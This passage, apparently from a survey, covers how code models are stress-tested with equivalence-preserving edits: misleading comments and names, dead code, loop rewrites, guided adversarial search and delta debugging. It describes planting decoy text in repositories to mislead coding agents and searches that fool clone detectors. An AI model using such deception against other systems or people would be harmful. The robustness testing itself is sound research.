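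Renaming hurt more on LiveCodeBench, where the original functions had meaningful names. The researchers also had to change the names in the question. For example, `minimumCost(s='0011')` became `f(Var_1='0011')`.

Reasoning helped most against hints. It didn't reduce the percentage-point drop caused by print statements, and Lam and colleagues observed that models often worked the printed messages into their reasoning. Models also differed in which edits hurt them most. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to misleading comments and 32 to hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 to misleading comments and 13 to hints.

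Telling a model to ignore comments helped little when it had to answer at once. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 68% to 40% with misleading comments, and the instruction raised it only to 42%. The instruction helped more when the model reasoned step by step, raising its accuracy from 70% to 82%, compared with 92% on clean code.

Misleading text doesn't always lower scores. Lam and colleagues also gave models an output and asked for an input that would produce it. False comments slightly raised the average score on this task. The score can rise because several inputs may be correct, and a comment claiming that part of the code does nothing can lead a model to a simple one through a lucky shortcut.

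*Reasoning models*, which developers train to think at length before answering, mostly ignored the print statements but had more trouble with hints. The table shows how hints affected each model on LiveCodeBench, including the average number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) it used for reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | With hint | Tokens without hint | With hint |
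|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 | 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B kept nearly all their accuracy but used more than twice as many tokens, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect. For o3-mini, more reasoning was associated with a larger drop in accuracy. QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens on 4 of the 479 questions. On one of them, it found the right answer early, then repeatedly tried to reconcile it with the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" over and over.

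The 17 models date from 2024, but newer models are also affected. In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied CodeCrash's edits to other programming problems and tested 26 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Performance fell by 14.1% on average. Some testers also plant false text in repositories, in the form of decoy strings and methods, to mislead coding agents.

### When names are evidence

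One objection to all these tests is that names carry real information. A programmer who calls a variable `tax` tells the reader something that the arithmetic doesn't. Consider this function after renaming:

```python
def f1(v1):
    return v1 * 0.2
```

The code might calculate a tax, a tip or a discount. Nobody could tell which from the code alone, so a model should not be faulted for a vague summary.

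Le and colleagues distinguish two channels in code, the structure that determines what it does and the names that convey what it is for. They asked models to summarise programs before and after renaming, and had GPT-4o score the summaries against reference descriptions. For whole classes in ClassEval, the average score fell from 87 to 68 out of 100. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game when the code had its original names, but after renaming it only described updates to a grid line by line.

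On LiveCodeBench, no model's summary score fell by more than 6 points, and one rose slightly. The variable names there were typically two characters long, compared with eight in ClassEval, so renaming removed much less information. The structure of a familiar algorithm also often reveals its purpose. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how informative the original names were. A tester could make a fairer comparison by asking programmers to summarise the same renamed code, or by replacing names with synonyms that preserve the information.

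In code completion, too, names are evidence of what the code should do. If a prompt ends after `def average(items):`, the function's name is the main clue to what should follow. If a tester changes it to `maximum`, it is reasonable for the model to write code that finds the largest item. In program repair, it is less clear whether renaming changes the task. A variable called `largest` may help a model find a reversed comparison, but a good bug report can supply the same information.

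In output prediction, the code and the input fully determine the answer, so mistakes after renaming can't be due to lost information. Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names helped models recall memorised answers. To check this, they gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs, and counted how often each model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3.

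Memorization can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, even with the original names, yet look-alike names lowered its accuracy there from 99.3% to 91.8%.

The objection also has some force in output prediction when a model must answer immediately. Names and comments in ordinary code are usually accurate, so relying on them is a sensible way to guess. This may explain why a model answers wrongly when the tester makes them false, but the objection is much weaker if the model can work through the code before answering.

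## Rewriting control flow and expressions, and adding code that does nothing

Unlike edits to names and comments, which are mostly for readers, structural edits rewrite the loops, conditions and arithmetic that the computer executes in an equivalent form, or add code that has no effect. They test whether a model can follow a computation written in an unfamiliar way. Hort and colleagues found 28 publications that used semantics-preserving transformations. Twelve added dead code, nine turned `for` loops into `while` loops, four split compound conditions and three swapped the branches of an `if`.

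Each transformation needs a pattern, a rewrite, and an applicability condition that determines which candidate sites are safe to change. Mahmud and colleagues give conditions for their 14 transformations and say these were the difficult part, because a condition must exclude every unsafe case, not just the common ones. The table covers edits to conditions and expressions in Python code.

| Transformation | Pattern | Rewrite | Applicability condition |
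|---|---|---|---|
| Swap branches | `if A: X else: Y` | `if not (A): Y else: X` | The `if` has a plain `else` |
| Split a conjunction | `if A and B: X else: Y` | An `if B` inside an `if A`, each with `else: Y` | A still comes before B |
| Mirror a comparison | `a < b` | `b > a` | There are only two operands, and evaluating them changes nothing else |
| Reorder operands | `a + b` | `b + a` | The same, and order doesn't matter for the operands' types |
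| Negate twice | `if A` | `if not not (A)` | The program uses only whether A is true |
| Split a string | `"timeout"` | `"time" + "out"` | The string isn't part of a larger operation |

### Conditions

Swapping the branches of an `if` looks like this:

```python
# Before
if cached or offline:
    read_copy()
else:
    download()

# After
if not (cached or offline):
    download()
else:
    read_copy()
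```

The parentheses are essential because Python applies `not` before `or`. Without them, the condition would mean "(not cached) or offline", and the program would try to download whenever it was offline.

Some tools remove the negation, turning `not (x < y)` into `x >= y`. Like the earlier rewrite of `x > 2`, this fails on NaN. It also fails on sets, because Python's `<` tests whether one set is a proper subset of another. For `{1}` and `{2}`, both `x < y` and `x >= y` are false. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, avoid the problem by keeping the `not`.

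Splitting a conjunction requires a second copy of the `else` branch:

```python
# Before
if user and user.active:
    greet(user)
else:
    ask_to_log_in()

# After
if user:
    if user.active:
        greet(user)
    else:
        ask_to_log_in()
else:
    ask_to_log_in()
```

If a tool keeps only the inner `else`, the program does nothing and raises no error when there is no user. The order of the two conditions also matters. Python stops evaluating an `and` at the first false part, so the original never looks up `user.active` when `user` is `None`. A variant that tested `user.active` first would crash in that case.

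### Comparisons and arithmetic

Mirroring a comparison turns `x > 2` into `2 < x`. It can change the meaning of a chained comparison such as `0 < x < 10`, which means `0 < x and x < 10`. If a tool mirrors only the first pair, the result is `x > 0 < 10`, which no longer limits `x` to values below 10. Mahmud and colleagues exclude chained comparisons from this transformation.

Evaluation order can also matter. Suppose `it` yields 1 and then 2. The comparison `next(it) < next(it)` evaluates `1 < 2`, which is true. Swapping the operands and reversing the operator gives `next(it) > next(it)`, which still fetches 1 first, so it evaluates `1 > 2`, which is false.

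Swapping the operands of an addition is safe for two ordinary numbers but not for strings or lists. For example, `"ab" + "cd"` and `"cd" + "ab"` are different strings. A programmer can also give a class any rule for addition. Python code rarely states its types, so Mahmud and colleagues use a program called Astroid to infer them. They swap two operands only if Astroid infers, for each one independently, a type known to be safe for that operator. They never swap the operands of `and` or `or`, because swapping them would break conditions like `user and user.active`.

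Even with numbers, a tool can swap the two sides of one operation but can't freely rearrange a longer sum, because computers round after each step. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6.

Double negation is safe in the condition of an `if` or `while`, but it can change the result where code uses the value itself. For example, `return items or default` returns a list, but `return not not (items or default)` returns `True` or `False`. Splitting a string into concatenated parts can also change the result because of operator precedence. `"abcd" * 2` gives `abcdabcd`, but `"ab" + "cd" * 2` gives `abcdcd`. Mahmud and colleagues skip strings that are part of such an operation, along with strings in type annotations and several other places.

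### Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop

A simple version of this transformation counts through the positions in a list. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska use this method, which turns the function `f` into:

```python
def f(items):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(items):
        x = items[i]
        if x > 2:
            total += x
        i += 1
    return total
```

This works for lists but raises an error if `items` is a generator, which produces values one at a time and has no length. A set has a length but no positions, so `items[i]` also fails for sets.

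A loop containing `continue`, which skips to the next round, can fail more quietly. Suppose the original loop was:

```python
for x in items:
    if x <= 2:
        continue
    total += x
```

If a tool puts `i += 1` at the end of the new loop's body, `continue` skips it. With the input `[1, 3, 5]`, the variant loops forever on the 1. With `[3, 5]`, it correctly returns 8, so a test that uses only large numbers would not reveal the fault.

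A safer rewrite copies what Python does. Snarky.ca's *Unravelling `for` statements* explains that a `for` loop first calls the equivalent of `iter()` to get an *iterator*, an object that returns values one at a time. The loop then calls the equivalent of `next()` for each value until the iterator raises a `StopIteration` exception. This works for generators and sets as well as lists. `iter()` also accepts older kinds of sequence that support only lookup by position.

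Mahmud and colleagues use this approach, and also handle the `else` clause that Python allows after a loop. The clause runs when the loop finishes normally, but not when it ends through `break`. This function returns the first number above 2, or `None` if there isn't one:

```python
def first_big(items):
    for x in items:
        if x > 2:
            result = x
            break
    else:
        result = None
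    return result
```

Following their description, the variant looks like this:

```python
def first_big(items):
    it_k3f = iter(items)
    finished_k3f = True
    while True:
        try:
            x = next(it_k3f)
        except StopIteration:
            break
        if x > 2:
            result = x
            finished_k3f = False
            break
    if finished_k3f:
        result = None
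    return result
```

With the input `[1, 3, 5]`, the first call to `next` returns 1 and the second returns 3. The variant stores 3, sets the flag to false and leaves the loop, so it skips the code that came from the `else` clause. With `[1, 2]`, the third call raises `StopIteration`. The flag is still true, and the function returns `None`. A `continue` would be safe here because it goes straight back to the call to `next`.

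The rewrite needs several precautions:

- *Only the loop's own breaks set the flag.* A `break` inside a nested loop ends that inner loop, so the tool leaves it alone.
- *The body stays outside the `try`.* Otherwise, if the body itself raised `StopIteration`, the handler would catch it and end the loop early.
- *New names must not clash.* Mahmud and colleagues add a random suffix, like `k3f` here.
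- *Tuples need parentheses.* In `for step in load, save:`, the loop goes through two functions. But `iter(load, save)` has a different meaning in Python: call `load` repeatedly until it returns something equal to `save`. The tool must write `iter((load, save))`.
- *The built-in names must keep their usual meaning.* Code for linked lists often has a variable called `next`. The rewritten loop would try to call that variable, so Mahmud and colleagues skip the loop if `iter`, `next` or `StopIteration` has another meaning there.

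They also skip `async for` loops, which can pause while waiting for the next value. snarky.ca's *Unravelling `async for` loops* shows a similar translation, but it needs `aiter()`, an awaited `anext()` and a different exception, `StopAsyncIteration`. A tool could support these loops with a separate rule.

Even then, the variant isn't quite identical to the original. If the function calls `locals()`, the result includes the extra variables. The iterator may also stay in memory longer. For example, the loop might read lines from a generator that closes its file when Python discards it. After a `break`, standard Python discards a `for` loop's generator at once, but `it_k3f` keeps the generator in memory, and its file open, until the function returns. snarky.ca's translation mostly solves this by deleting the temporary variable after the loop.

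### Unrolling a loop

Unrolling writes out one round of a loop separately. The first round of a `while` loop can be unrolled by copying the loop's body into an `if` placed before it, but this doesn't work if the body contains a `break` that ends the loop. The copied `break` is outside the loop, so Python rejects the program or, if another loop surrounds the code, the `break` ends that one instead.

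Mahmud and colleagues avoid this by keeping an outer `while`:

```python
# Before
while n > 0:
    n = step(n)

# After
while n > 0:
    n = step(n)
    while n > 0:
        n = step(n)
    break
```

A `break` in the first copy now correctly leaves the outer loop. The program also evaluates the condition as many times as before, which matters if the condition has side effects. The transformation skips loops with an `else` clause, because the added `break` would prevent the clause from running.

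Orvalho and Kwiatkowska instead move the last iteration to after the loop. They change the loop's condition from `i < len(nums)` to `i < len(nums) - 1`, then process the remaining item, if there is one. If a `break` ends the loop early, `i` still points to the current item, so the code after the loop would process that item again unless the rewrite accounts for this.

### Wrapping code in guards and error handlers

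A tester can put a block inside an `if` whose condition is always true. Mahmud and colleagues generate such conditions at random from a grammar, with a setting that controls their complexity. The condition must hold for every value, and even `x == x` is false when `x` is NaN. Mahmud and colleagues skip blocks that start with a docstring, since Python no longer treats the text as documentation once it is inside an `if`.

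Another option is to wrap a block in an error handler that does nothing:

```python
try:
    total = load(path)
except Exception:
    raise
```

The bare `raise` passes the same error on to the caller, which Rabin and Alipour's handler did not do. Mahmud and colleagues catch only `Exception` because a handler for everything would also catch the `KeyboardInterrupt` that Python raises when a user interrupts the program. If the code uses the name `Exception` for something else, the handler can fail with a new error. That happens only when the block raises an error, so ordinary tests may miss it.

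### Code that never runs

Code that never runs can still change a Python program:

```python
rate = 0.2

def tax(price):
    if False:
        rate = 0
    return price * rate
```

`tax(100)` returns 20.0 without the `if False` block but raises an error with it. Python determines which variables are local to a function before running it, and an assignment anywhere in the function makes a name local. The `rate` in the last line therefore refers to a local variable that never gets a value. Similarly, an unreachable `yield` turns a function into a generator, so calling it no longer returns the result.

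Published tools don't always account for this rule. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) add nested loops to Python programs used as cybersecurity challenges. The outermost loop never runs, though complicated expressions make this hard to see. The inner loops may reuse variable names from the original program to add confusion. They argue that this can't change the program's meaning because the inner loops are unreachable, but a loop variable also counts as an assignment. If an inner loop used the name `rate` inside `tax`, the function would fail as above. They did check that a reference solution still solved each variant, which would reveal the fault if the solution depended on the broken function.

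The dead-code inserter described in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) fills a dummy loop or `if` with statements copied from nearby code. Copying from the same function largely avoids turning a non-local name into a local one, because any name the copied statements assign is normally local already.

Adding a variable that nothing reads also leaves the behavior of most functions unchanged. Mahmud and colleagues add such variables and assign them strings that an agent might search for, so that the search leads to the wrong place. They skip functions that can inspect their own variables, for example through `locals()` or `eval`.

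### Adding or moving methods

Adding an unused method to a class can change what a program does, because a class can inspect its own contents. For example, a *metaclass*, which controls how Python builds a class, might register every method as a command that users can run. The new method would then appear in the program's menu.

Framework base classes can have similar effects. Python's `Protocol` describes the methods an object must have:

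```python
@runtime_checkable
class Closeable(Protocol):
    def close(self): ...
```

An open file has the methods that `Closeable` requires, so `isinstance(file, Closeable)` is true. If a tester adds an `archive` method to `Closeable`, the check becomes false because files have no such method.

Mahmud and colleagues skip classes that declare a metaclass or customise how Python looks up their attributes. They also skip classes that inherit from `Protocol`, `Enum`, the data-validation class `BaseModel` and several others. They recognise these parent classes by the name written in the class definition. As described, this would miss a class that inherits from `BaseModel` indirectly, through one of the project's own classes.

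Inheritance creates a second gap. They skip a class that already declares a method with the chosen name, but their written condition doesn't mention inherited methods:

```python
class Report:
    def save(self):
        write(self.text)

class MonthlyReport(Report):
    def save(self, *args, **kwargs):  # added by the tool
        if False:
            pass
```

Before the edit, a monthly report used the `save` method of `Report`. Now it uses the added `save` method, which saves nothing and raises no error. This name clash is plausible because the tool takes names for the methods it adds from the bug report.

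A tester can also change the order of methods. For the master's thesis *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) generated ten random method orders for each Java class and chose the one with the largest total displacement, Σ|*p(i)* − *i*|, where *p(i)* is the new position of method *i*. Method order rarely matters in Java, but if a Python class defines two methods with the same name, the later one replaces the earlier one, so moving them can change which one runs.

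Drăgoi also applied six control-flow rewrites to all the Java source files. One expands `i++` to `i = i + 1`, which is safe when `i++` is a statement on its own. But `items[i++]` reads the item at the old position before increasing `i`, so replacing it with `items[i = i + 1]` makes the code read the next item instead.

### Hazards in C

Variables in C often exist only inside the block or loop that declares them. Hort and colleagues found that a published transformation for moving declarations into loops had overlooked this. Their example works like the following:

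```c
/* Before */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    read_row(i);
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    print_row(i);

/* After */
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    read_row(i);
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    print_row(i);
```

The second loop now refers to a variable that no longer exists, so the compiler rejects the program. If the file also has a global variable called `i`, the program compiles, but the second loop changes that variable instead. Wrapping code in a guard that is always true can cause the same problem, because code after the braces can't use variables declared inside them.

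*Macros*, abbreviations that the compiler replaces with other text before parsing the program, can also make a rewrite unsafe. Suppose a file defines `WIDTH` as `1 + 5`, without parentheses. Then `WIDTH * 2` becomes `1 + 5 * 2`, which is 11, while `2 * WIDTH` becomes `2 * 1 + 5`, which is 7. A tool that swaps the operands of what looks like an ordinary multiplication, without expanding the macro, would therefore change the result.

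C functions can also contain *inline assembly*, processor instructions written directly into the code. Hort and colleagues found that one tool's renaming rule didn't account for it. Unrolling a loop copies any assembly inside it, which can define the same name twice if the assembly contains a named jump target.

Adding code that does nothing can still change the output of a C program with *undefined behaviour*, for which the language standard sets no requirements. For example, a write past the end of an array might overwrite a neighbouring variable, and adding an unused variable can change which variable is next to the array. This matters for vulnerability detection, where many of the seed programs contain this kind of error.

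Differences in integer arithmetic can also make a rewrite safe in Python but dangerous in C. Moving the last iteration out of a loop changes the limit from `n` to `n - 1`. For an empty list in Python, the new limit is -1 and the loop doesn't run. If `n` is an unsigned integer in C, subtracting 1 from 0 gives the largest number the type can hold, so the loop runs far past the end of the array.

Some studies avoid part of this difficulty by using a weaker definition of semantics preservation. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) call a transformation semantics-preserving if it leaves the vulnerability label unchanged. Their transformations include reordering a function's parameters, which would break existing calls, and moving a function's body into a new function, which can change the function name in log messages. These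 edits are suitable for testing whether a model predicts the right label, but not for tests that run the code in its original project.

### Skipping any site that might be unsafe

A short benchmark function is usually self-contained, so the tool can analyze all its variables, and often only the returned value matters. In a repository, a name may come from another file, the types of many values are unknown, and a framework may inspect classes or call methods by name.

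Scale makes rare errors much more likely to matter. Mahmud and colleagues say that a single variant of a repository can involve edits at thousands of sites. Suppose a rule is wrong at one site in 1,000, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a function with three edited sites is about 0.3%. In a repository with 2,000 edited sites, it is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

They therefore treat every transformation as cautiously as renaming, and skip any site where they can't confirm that the applicability condition holds. For example, if Astroid can't determine the type of one operand, the tool leaves the addition unchanged, even if the operands are almost certainly numbers.

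*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) describes a tool that gives a language model the reference manual for Rust, a systems programming language. The model has to find constructs with equivalent forms, give the conditions under which they are equivalent, and write code to perform the rewrite. It could include conditions that a programmer would forget, but it might also misread the manual, so the rules still need checking.

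Another approach is to make the edit first and check it afterwards. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) describes discarding variants that fail to compile or fail when run. This can keep useful edits that the skip-if-unsure rule would reject, but it misses faulty edits in code that no check runs. The skip-if-unsure rule doesn't depend on tests, and a tester can use both approaches.

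### How caution favours simple code

Skipping uncertain sites changes which code a test covers. Consider this function:

```python
def deadline(start, extra):
    grace = 24 + 12
    return start + extra + grace
```

A cautious tool can swap 24 and 12 because both are numbers. It can't swap `start` and `extra`, because as far as the function shows, they could be strings or instances of a custom class. So the edit changes the line that is easiest to understand and leaves the main calculation as it was.

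The conditions for structural edits exclude framework classes, functions that inspect their own variables, and expressions with unknown types. Such code is probably harder for models too, because they have to work out information that the code leaves implicit. If so, the test may underestimate how much structural edits would hurt performance across the whole repository. No study cited here has measured the size of this effect, and the excluded code might be no more sensitive to these edits than the rest.

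Transformations also differ in how often they can be applied. Hort and colleagues tried to apply the 16 transformations that had passed their manual check to 2,732 C functions. They could insert unexecuted code into every function, but could change loop structures in only 308 and rewrite compound `if` statements in 513. One transformation, for access to array elements, applied to only three. If a tester pools all the variants, inserted code affects the overall result far more than rewritten loops do, and the loop results come only from functions that contain a suitable loop.

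Testers can reveal these biases by reporting how many candidate sites they found and how many they skipped for each transformation. They can also compare transformations using only the seed programs where all of them apply, though there may be few such programs.

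## Choosing where to edit and how much

The same rewrite can test different things depending on where it goes. This function charges non-members an extra 1 per item:

```python
1  def cost(prices, member):
2      total = 0
3      count = 0
4      for p in prices:
5          total = total + p
6          count = count + 1
7      if member:
8          return total
9      return total + count
```

Suppose the question is what `cost([10, 20], True)` returns. The answer is 30. The function contains three additions, and for numeric prices a tester can swap the operands of any of them without changing the result:

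| Edited line | Does the line run? | Does it affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 5: `total = p + total` | Yes | Yes |
| 6: `count = 1 + count` | Yes | No |
| 9: `return count + total` | No | No |

These edits are matched because they apply the same transformation to the same program and differ mainly in where they are made. If a model fails only when the tester edits line 5, it probably has trouble with the rewritten calculation. If it fails just as often after the other two edits, unfamiliar text anywhere in the program seems to disturb it. The lines also differ in position and in how often they run, so the tester needs to see the pattern across many programs before drawing either conclusion.

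### Finding the lines that matter

An *execution trace* lists the lines of a program in the order they run, and a debugger or tracing tool can record it. For this question, the trace is 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, 4, 7, 8. Line 9 is not in the trace, so an edit there is off the executed path.

The trace includes line 6 but doesn't show that its result goes unused. To find this out, a tester works backwards from a chosen value to compute its *program slice*, the set of statements that can affect it. Line 8 returns `total`, which got its value on line 5 from `p` and the previous `total`. Those came from lines 4 and 2, and line 8 ran because of the condition on line 7. The slice is therefore lines 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. This slice is *dynamic* because it covers one run. A *static* slice covers every possible input, so it would also include the lines for `count`, which affect the result for non-members.

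A slice can still include statements that make no difference. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) gives the example of a short Perl program that multiplies the numbers from 0 to 5. Each multiplication uses the previous product, so a dynamic slice keeps them all, but the product is 0 after the first and the rest don't change it. Their prototype found this by skipping statements and checking whether the output stayed the same. It needed 176 partial runs for a program of about ten lines, so slicing is usually more practical.

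A tester has more freedom when editing code that doesn't run on the tested input. *QEMI* (2026) describes *equivalence modulo inputs*, a weaker standard from compiler research that requires two programs to agree only on a chosen set of inputs. By this standard, a tester could replace line 9 with `return 0`, because the answer for the member is still 30. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) traces the method to the compiler-testing tool Orion. A later tool, Athena, inserts and deletes code in regions that don't run, while Hermes edits code that does.

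*TorchProbe* (2023) describes using recorded values to edit the executed path in the same way. In `cost`, `total` is 0 the first time line 5 runs and 10 the second, so a tester could put that line inside `if total < 15:`. The answer stays 30, but the variant would leave out a third price if the list had one. Such edits suit output prediction on the recorded input, but not repair or summarising, where behaviour on other inputs also matters.

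### Near the defect or far from it

When the task is to find a bug, the choice of where to edit depends on where the defect is. For *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of vulnerability reports written by language models, two of the researchers marked and locked the lines that cause each vulnerability. They then applied 26 kinds of transformation to the rest of the code. Locking the lines prevents accidental repair of the defect, but it also means the results don't cover rewrites of those lines.

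The effect of an edit's distance from the defect is easy to confuse with the effect of the defect's position in the file. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models*, planted one-line faults in Python and Java programs and asked ten models for the faulty line. Of the faults the models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. Dead code added above a fault pushes it further down, which could lower accuracy by itself. Reordering the functions in Java programs, which adds no text, lowered accuracy by 83%. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of distance should therefore also insert the same code below the fault, where it doesn't move the faulty line.

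Code far from a fault can mislead a model. In one car simulation, the fault was in the line that moves the car vertically. After Haroon and colleagues added an unreachable block for debugging sensor values, a model blamed a logging call inside that block.

### Measuring the size of an edit

A tester can measure the size of a change by counting the tokens changed, the syntax-tree nodes changed, or the edits made in a variant. These measures often give different results. Renaming `total` in `cost`, swapping the operands on line 5, and adding an unused method are each one edit, but the rename changes five tokens, the swap exchanges two, and the new method might add fifty. One edit per variant is the most useful standard for finding causes, as long as the tester also reports the number of tokens changed.

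Size also has a definition based on the model's answers. In a review of robustness testing, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, give the distance from an input x to the nearest input on which the model M changes its answer:

Δ(x, M) = min { d(x, x′) : M(x′) ≠ M(x) }.

Here d measures the size of the change. For this kind of test, x′ must also be equivalent to x. No variant closer than Δ changes the answer, so a larger Δ means a more robust model. Finding one variant that changes the answer gives only an upper bound on Δ, because an untried variant closer to x may also change it.

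### One edit or several

If a variant contains one edit and the model reliably fails on it but not on the seed, the tester can attribute the failure to that edit. Combining edits usually makes the test harder but leaves the cause of a failure unclear. Haroon and colleagues applied each type of edit one to eight times per program. In Python, models found 42.9% of the faults after one application and 29.3% after eight. In Java, the figures were 15.8% and 8.6%.

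The first application seems to cause most of the loss in fault detection, since the test used only faults that the same model had already found in the unedited program. Some of that initial loss may be chance, though, because a model's answers can vary even on unchanged code.

To tell whether two edits interact, a tester needs four versions of each program. Suppose a model's accuracy is a hypothetical 90% on the seeds, 88% with edit A, 87% with edit B and 70% with both. The edits lower accuracy by 2 and 3 points separately, so together they should lower it by about 5 if they don't interact. They lower it by 20, so the interaction accounts for the other 15. The same design works when one of the changes is a new input instead of an edit. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) combines rewritten CRUXEval functions with altered inputs, on the hypothesis that the two together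 would lower scores further.

Testing every combination of n edits takes 2ⁿ versions of a program, so studies usually test only a few combinations. Haroon and colleagues combined misleading comments with misleading names, then added dead code to that pair. This shows how much dead code adds to the pair, but not whether dead code and misleading comments alone would have had as much effect as all three.

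### Random selection and guided search

Choosing edits at random estimates a model's average performance, but that average depends on how the tester draws the edits. Suppose a program has 90 places to rename a variable and 10 loops to rewrite. Choosing among all 100 sites gives 90% renamings, while choosing a transformation first and then a site gives 50%. For CETBench, Oza and colleagues drew whole sequences of edits at random, using a coin flip to decide whether each sequence should preserve the program's meaning. For sequences that should change it, they chose the number of breaking edits uniformly from one to the length of the sequence.

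Random selection can miss rare failures. If 2% of a program's variants make a model fail, 100 random variants have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but ten have only an 18% chance.

Guided search looks for such failures directly. It makes several candidate edits, tests the model on each, keeps those that bring the model closest to a wrong answer, and repeats. Early versions, like the attack on code2vec, calculated promising edits from the network's weights. Later ones needed only the model's confidence scores, and some needed only its answers. Paul and colleagues note that in all these methods, a search that may make larger changes succeeds more often but produces code further from the original. A search gives a worst-case score, which doesn't estimate how often ordinary edits cause errors.

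### Variants from a language model

A language model can also propose variants, by rewriting each program itself or by writing a rule that a tool then applies. In *SEMREP*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite programs directly, aiming to make the models better at editing code. The reward was a weighted sum of one score for compiling and another for giving the same outputs as the original on a set of tests. As written, this formula gives full reward to an unchanged copy, so anyone who used such a model to make test cases would have to measure separately how much each program had changed.

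The second approach is that of Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*. They tested *clone detectors*, models that estimate whether two programs do the same thing, on Python solutions to programming contests. Auto-SPT works in three steps:

1. *Design.* Gemini 2.5 Pro sees five programs and a list of the transformations it has already suggested, and describes a new one that would apply to all five. Hooda and colleagues collected 20 this way.
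2. *Implementation.* The model writes 20 candidate scripts for each transformation. The system runs each script on 1,000 programs and keeps the one with the highest average score. A variant scores 0 if it fails the program's unit tests, and otherwise scores its distance from the original according to the detector.
3. *Combination.* A search applies every transformation to the five best variants so far, discards results that are invalid or fail the tests, and keeps the five that the detector considers most distant. It repeats this ten times.

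A distance of 0 means the detector classifies the two programs as clones, and 1 means it classifies them as different. The table shows the average distance of the worst variant the search found for each program. The old transformations are renaming variables, rewriting conditions, exchanging loop types and swapping branches. The handwritten versions come from the earlier benchmark ReCode.

| Detector | Old, handwritten | Old, by Auto-SPT | Old, five scripts each | 20 new |
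|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Arctic Embed M | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The last two columns both use 20 scripts, so the big difference between them comes from new kinds of transformation rather than more scripts. Training CodeBERT on Auto-SPT's versions of the old transformations made it more robust to those, but only slightly more robust to the new ones. All four detectors are small compared with current chat models, which may respond differently.

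The generated scripts were not always better than handwritten ones. ReCode's handwritten renaming script changed 989 of 1,000 programs without breaking their tests, while Auto-SPT's generated one did so for 760. Each of the new transformations succeeded on between 11 and 840 programs.

Guided search also makes undetected errors more likely to remain in the selected variants. Suppose one variant in a thousand passes the unit tests but behaves differently on some other input. A good detector should rate that variant as different from the original, so the search will tend to keep it. Testers should therefore check the variants it selects more carefully than they would a random sample.

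### Should edits look natural?

Auto-SPT's transformations, such as "Cyclic Variable Rotation with Lambda Chaining", produce code that few programmers would write. This is acceptable when testing a model for detecting disguised malware, because the model has to handle strange code. But in a test of what a model relies on in ordinary code, any failure could be due to the strangeness of the code rather than the removal of something the model relied on.

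In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) argue for natural-looking edits. They worked with models at Facebook that review code changes and predict, for example, whether a change will slow the software down. To explain a warning, they looked for a small edit that removes it. If replacing one function call removes the warning, that call is the likely reason for it. They required that the edit change both the model's prediction and the true answer, and that the edited code could plausibly come from the same source as the training data. In the terms used here, their explanations are contrast edits.

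Cito and colleagues' example of a bad edit replaces a returned value with `await 5`, which makes no sense as code. A model might stop giving its warning only because the edited code is unlike its training data, and the edit would then misidentify what caused the warning. To avoid this, they hid tokens and had a language model fill the gaps with plausible replacements. They tried single tokens first and then larger groups, changed every occurrence of a name together, and preferred edits that were close to one another.

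Three Facebook engineers and researchers reviewed 30 predictions with these explanations. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged whether the model's prediction was right in 26 cases. The sample is small, and the gap-filling did not always produce sensible code; some edits called methods that didn't exist. Cito and colleagues also could not enforce the requirement that the true answer changes, and relied on the models being mostly accurate.

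### Shrinking a failing variant

When a model fails on a variant with many edits, the tester can search for a small subset that still causes the failure. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced *delta debugging*, a method for this search. Zeller used it to find which code changes had broken a program, but it works equally well for finding which edits make a model fail.

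Suppose a variant has eight edits. Edit 3 gives a variable a misleading name and edit 6 rewrites a loop. The model can cope with either but not with both, and the tester doesn't know this yet. The model answers correctly with no edits and wrongly with all eight. The search splits the edits in half and tests each half:

| Step | Edits applied | Model's answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | Right | |
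| 2 | 5 6 7 8 | Right | The failure needs edits from both halves |
| 3 | 1 2, with 5 6 7 8 | Right | |
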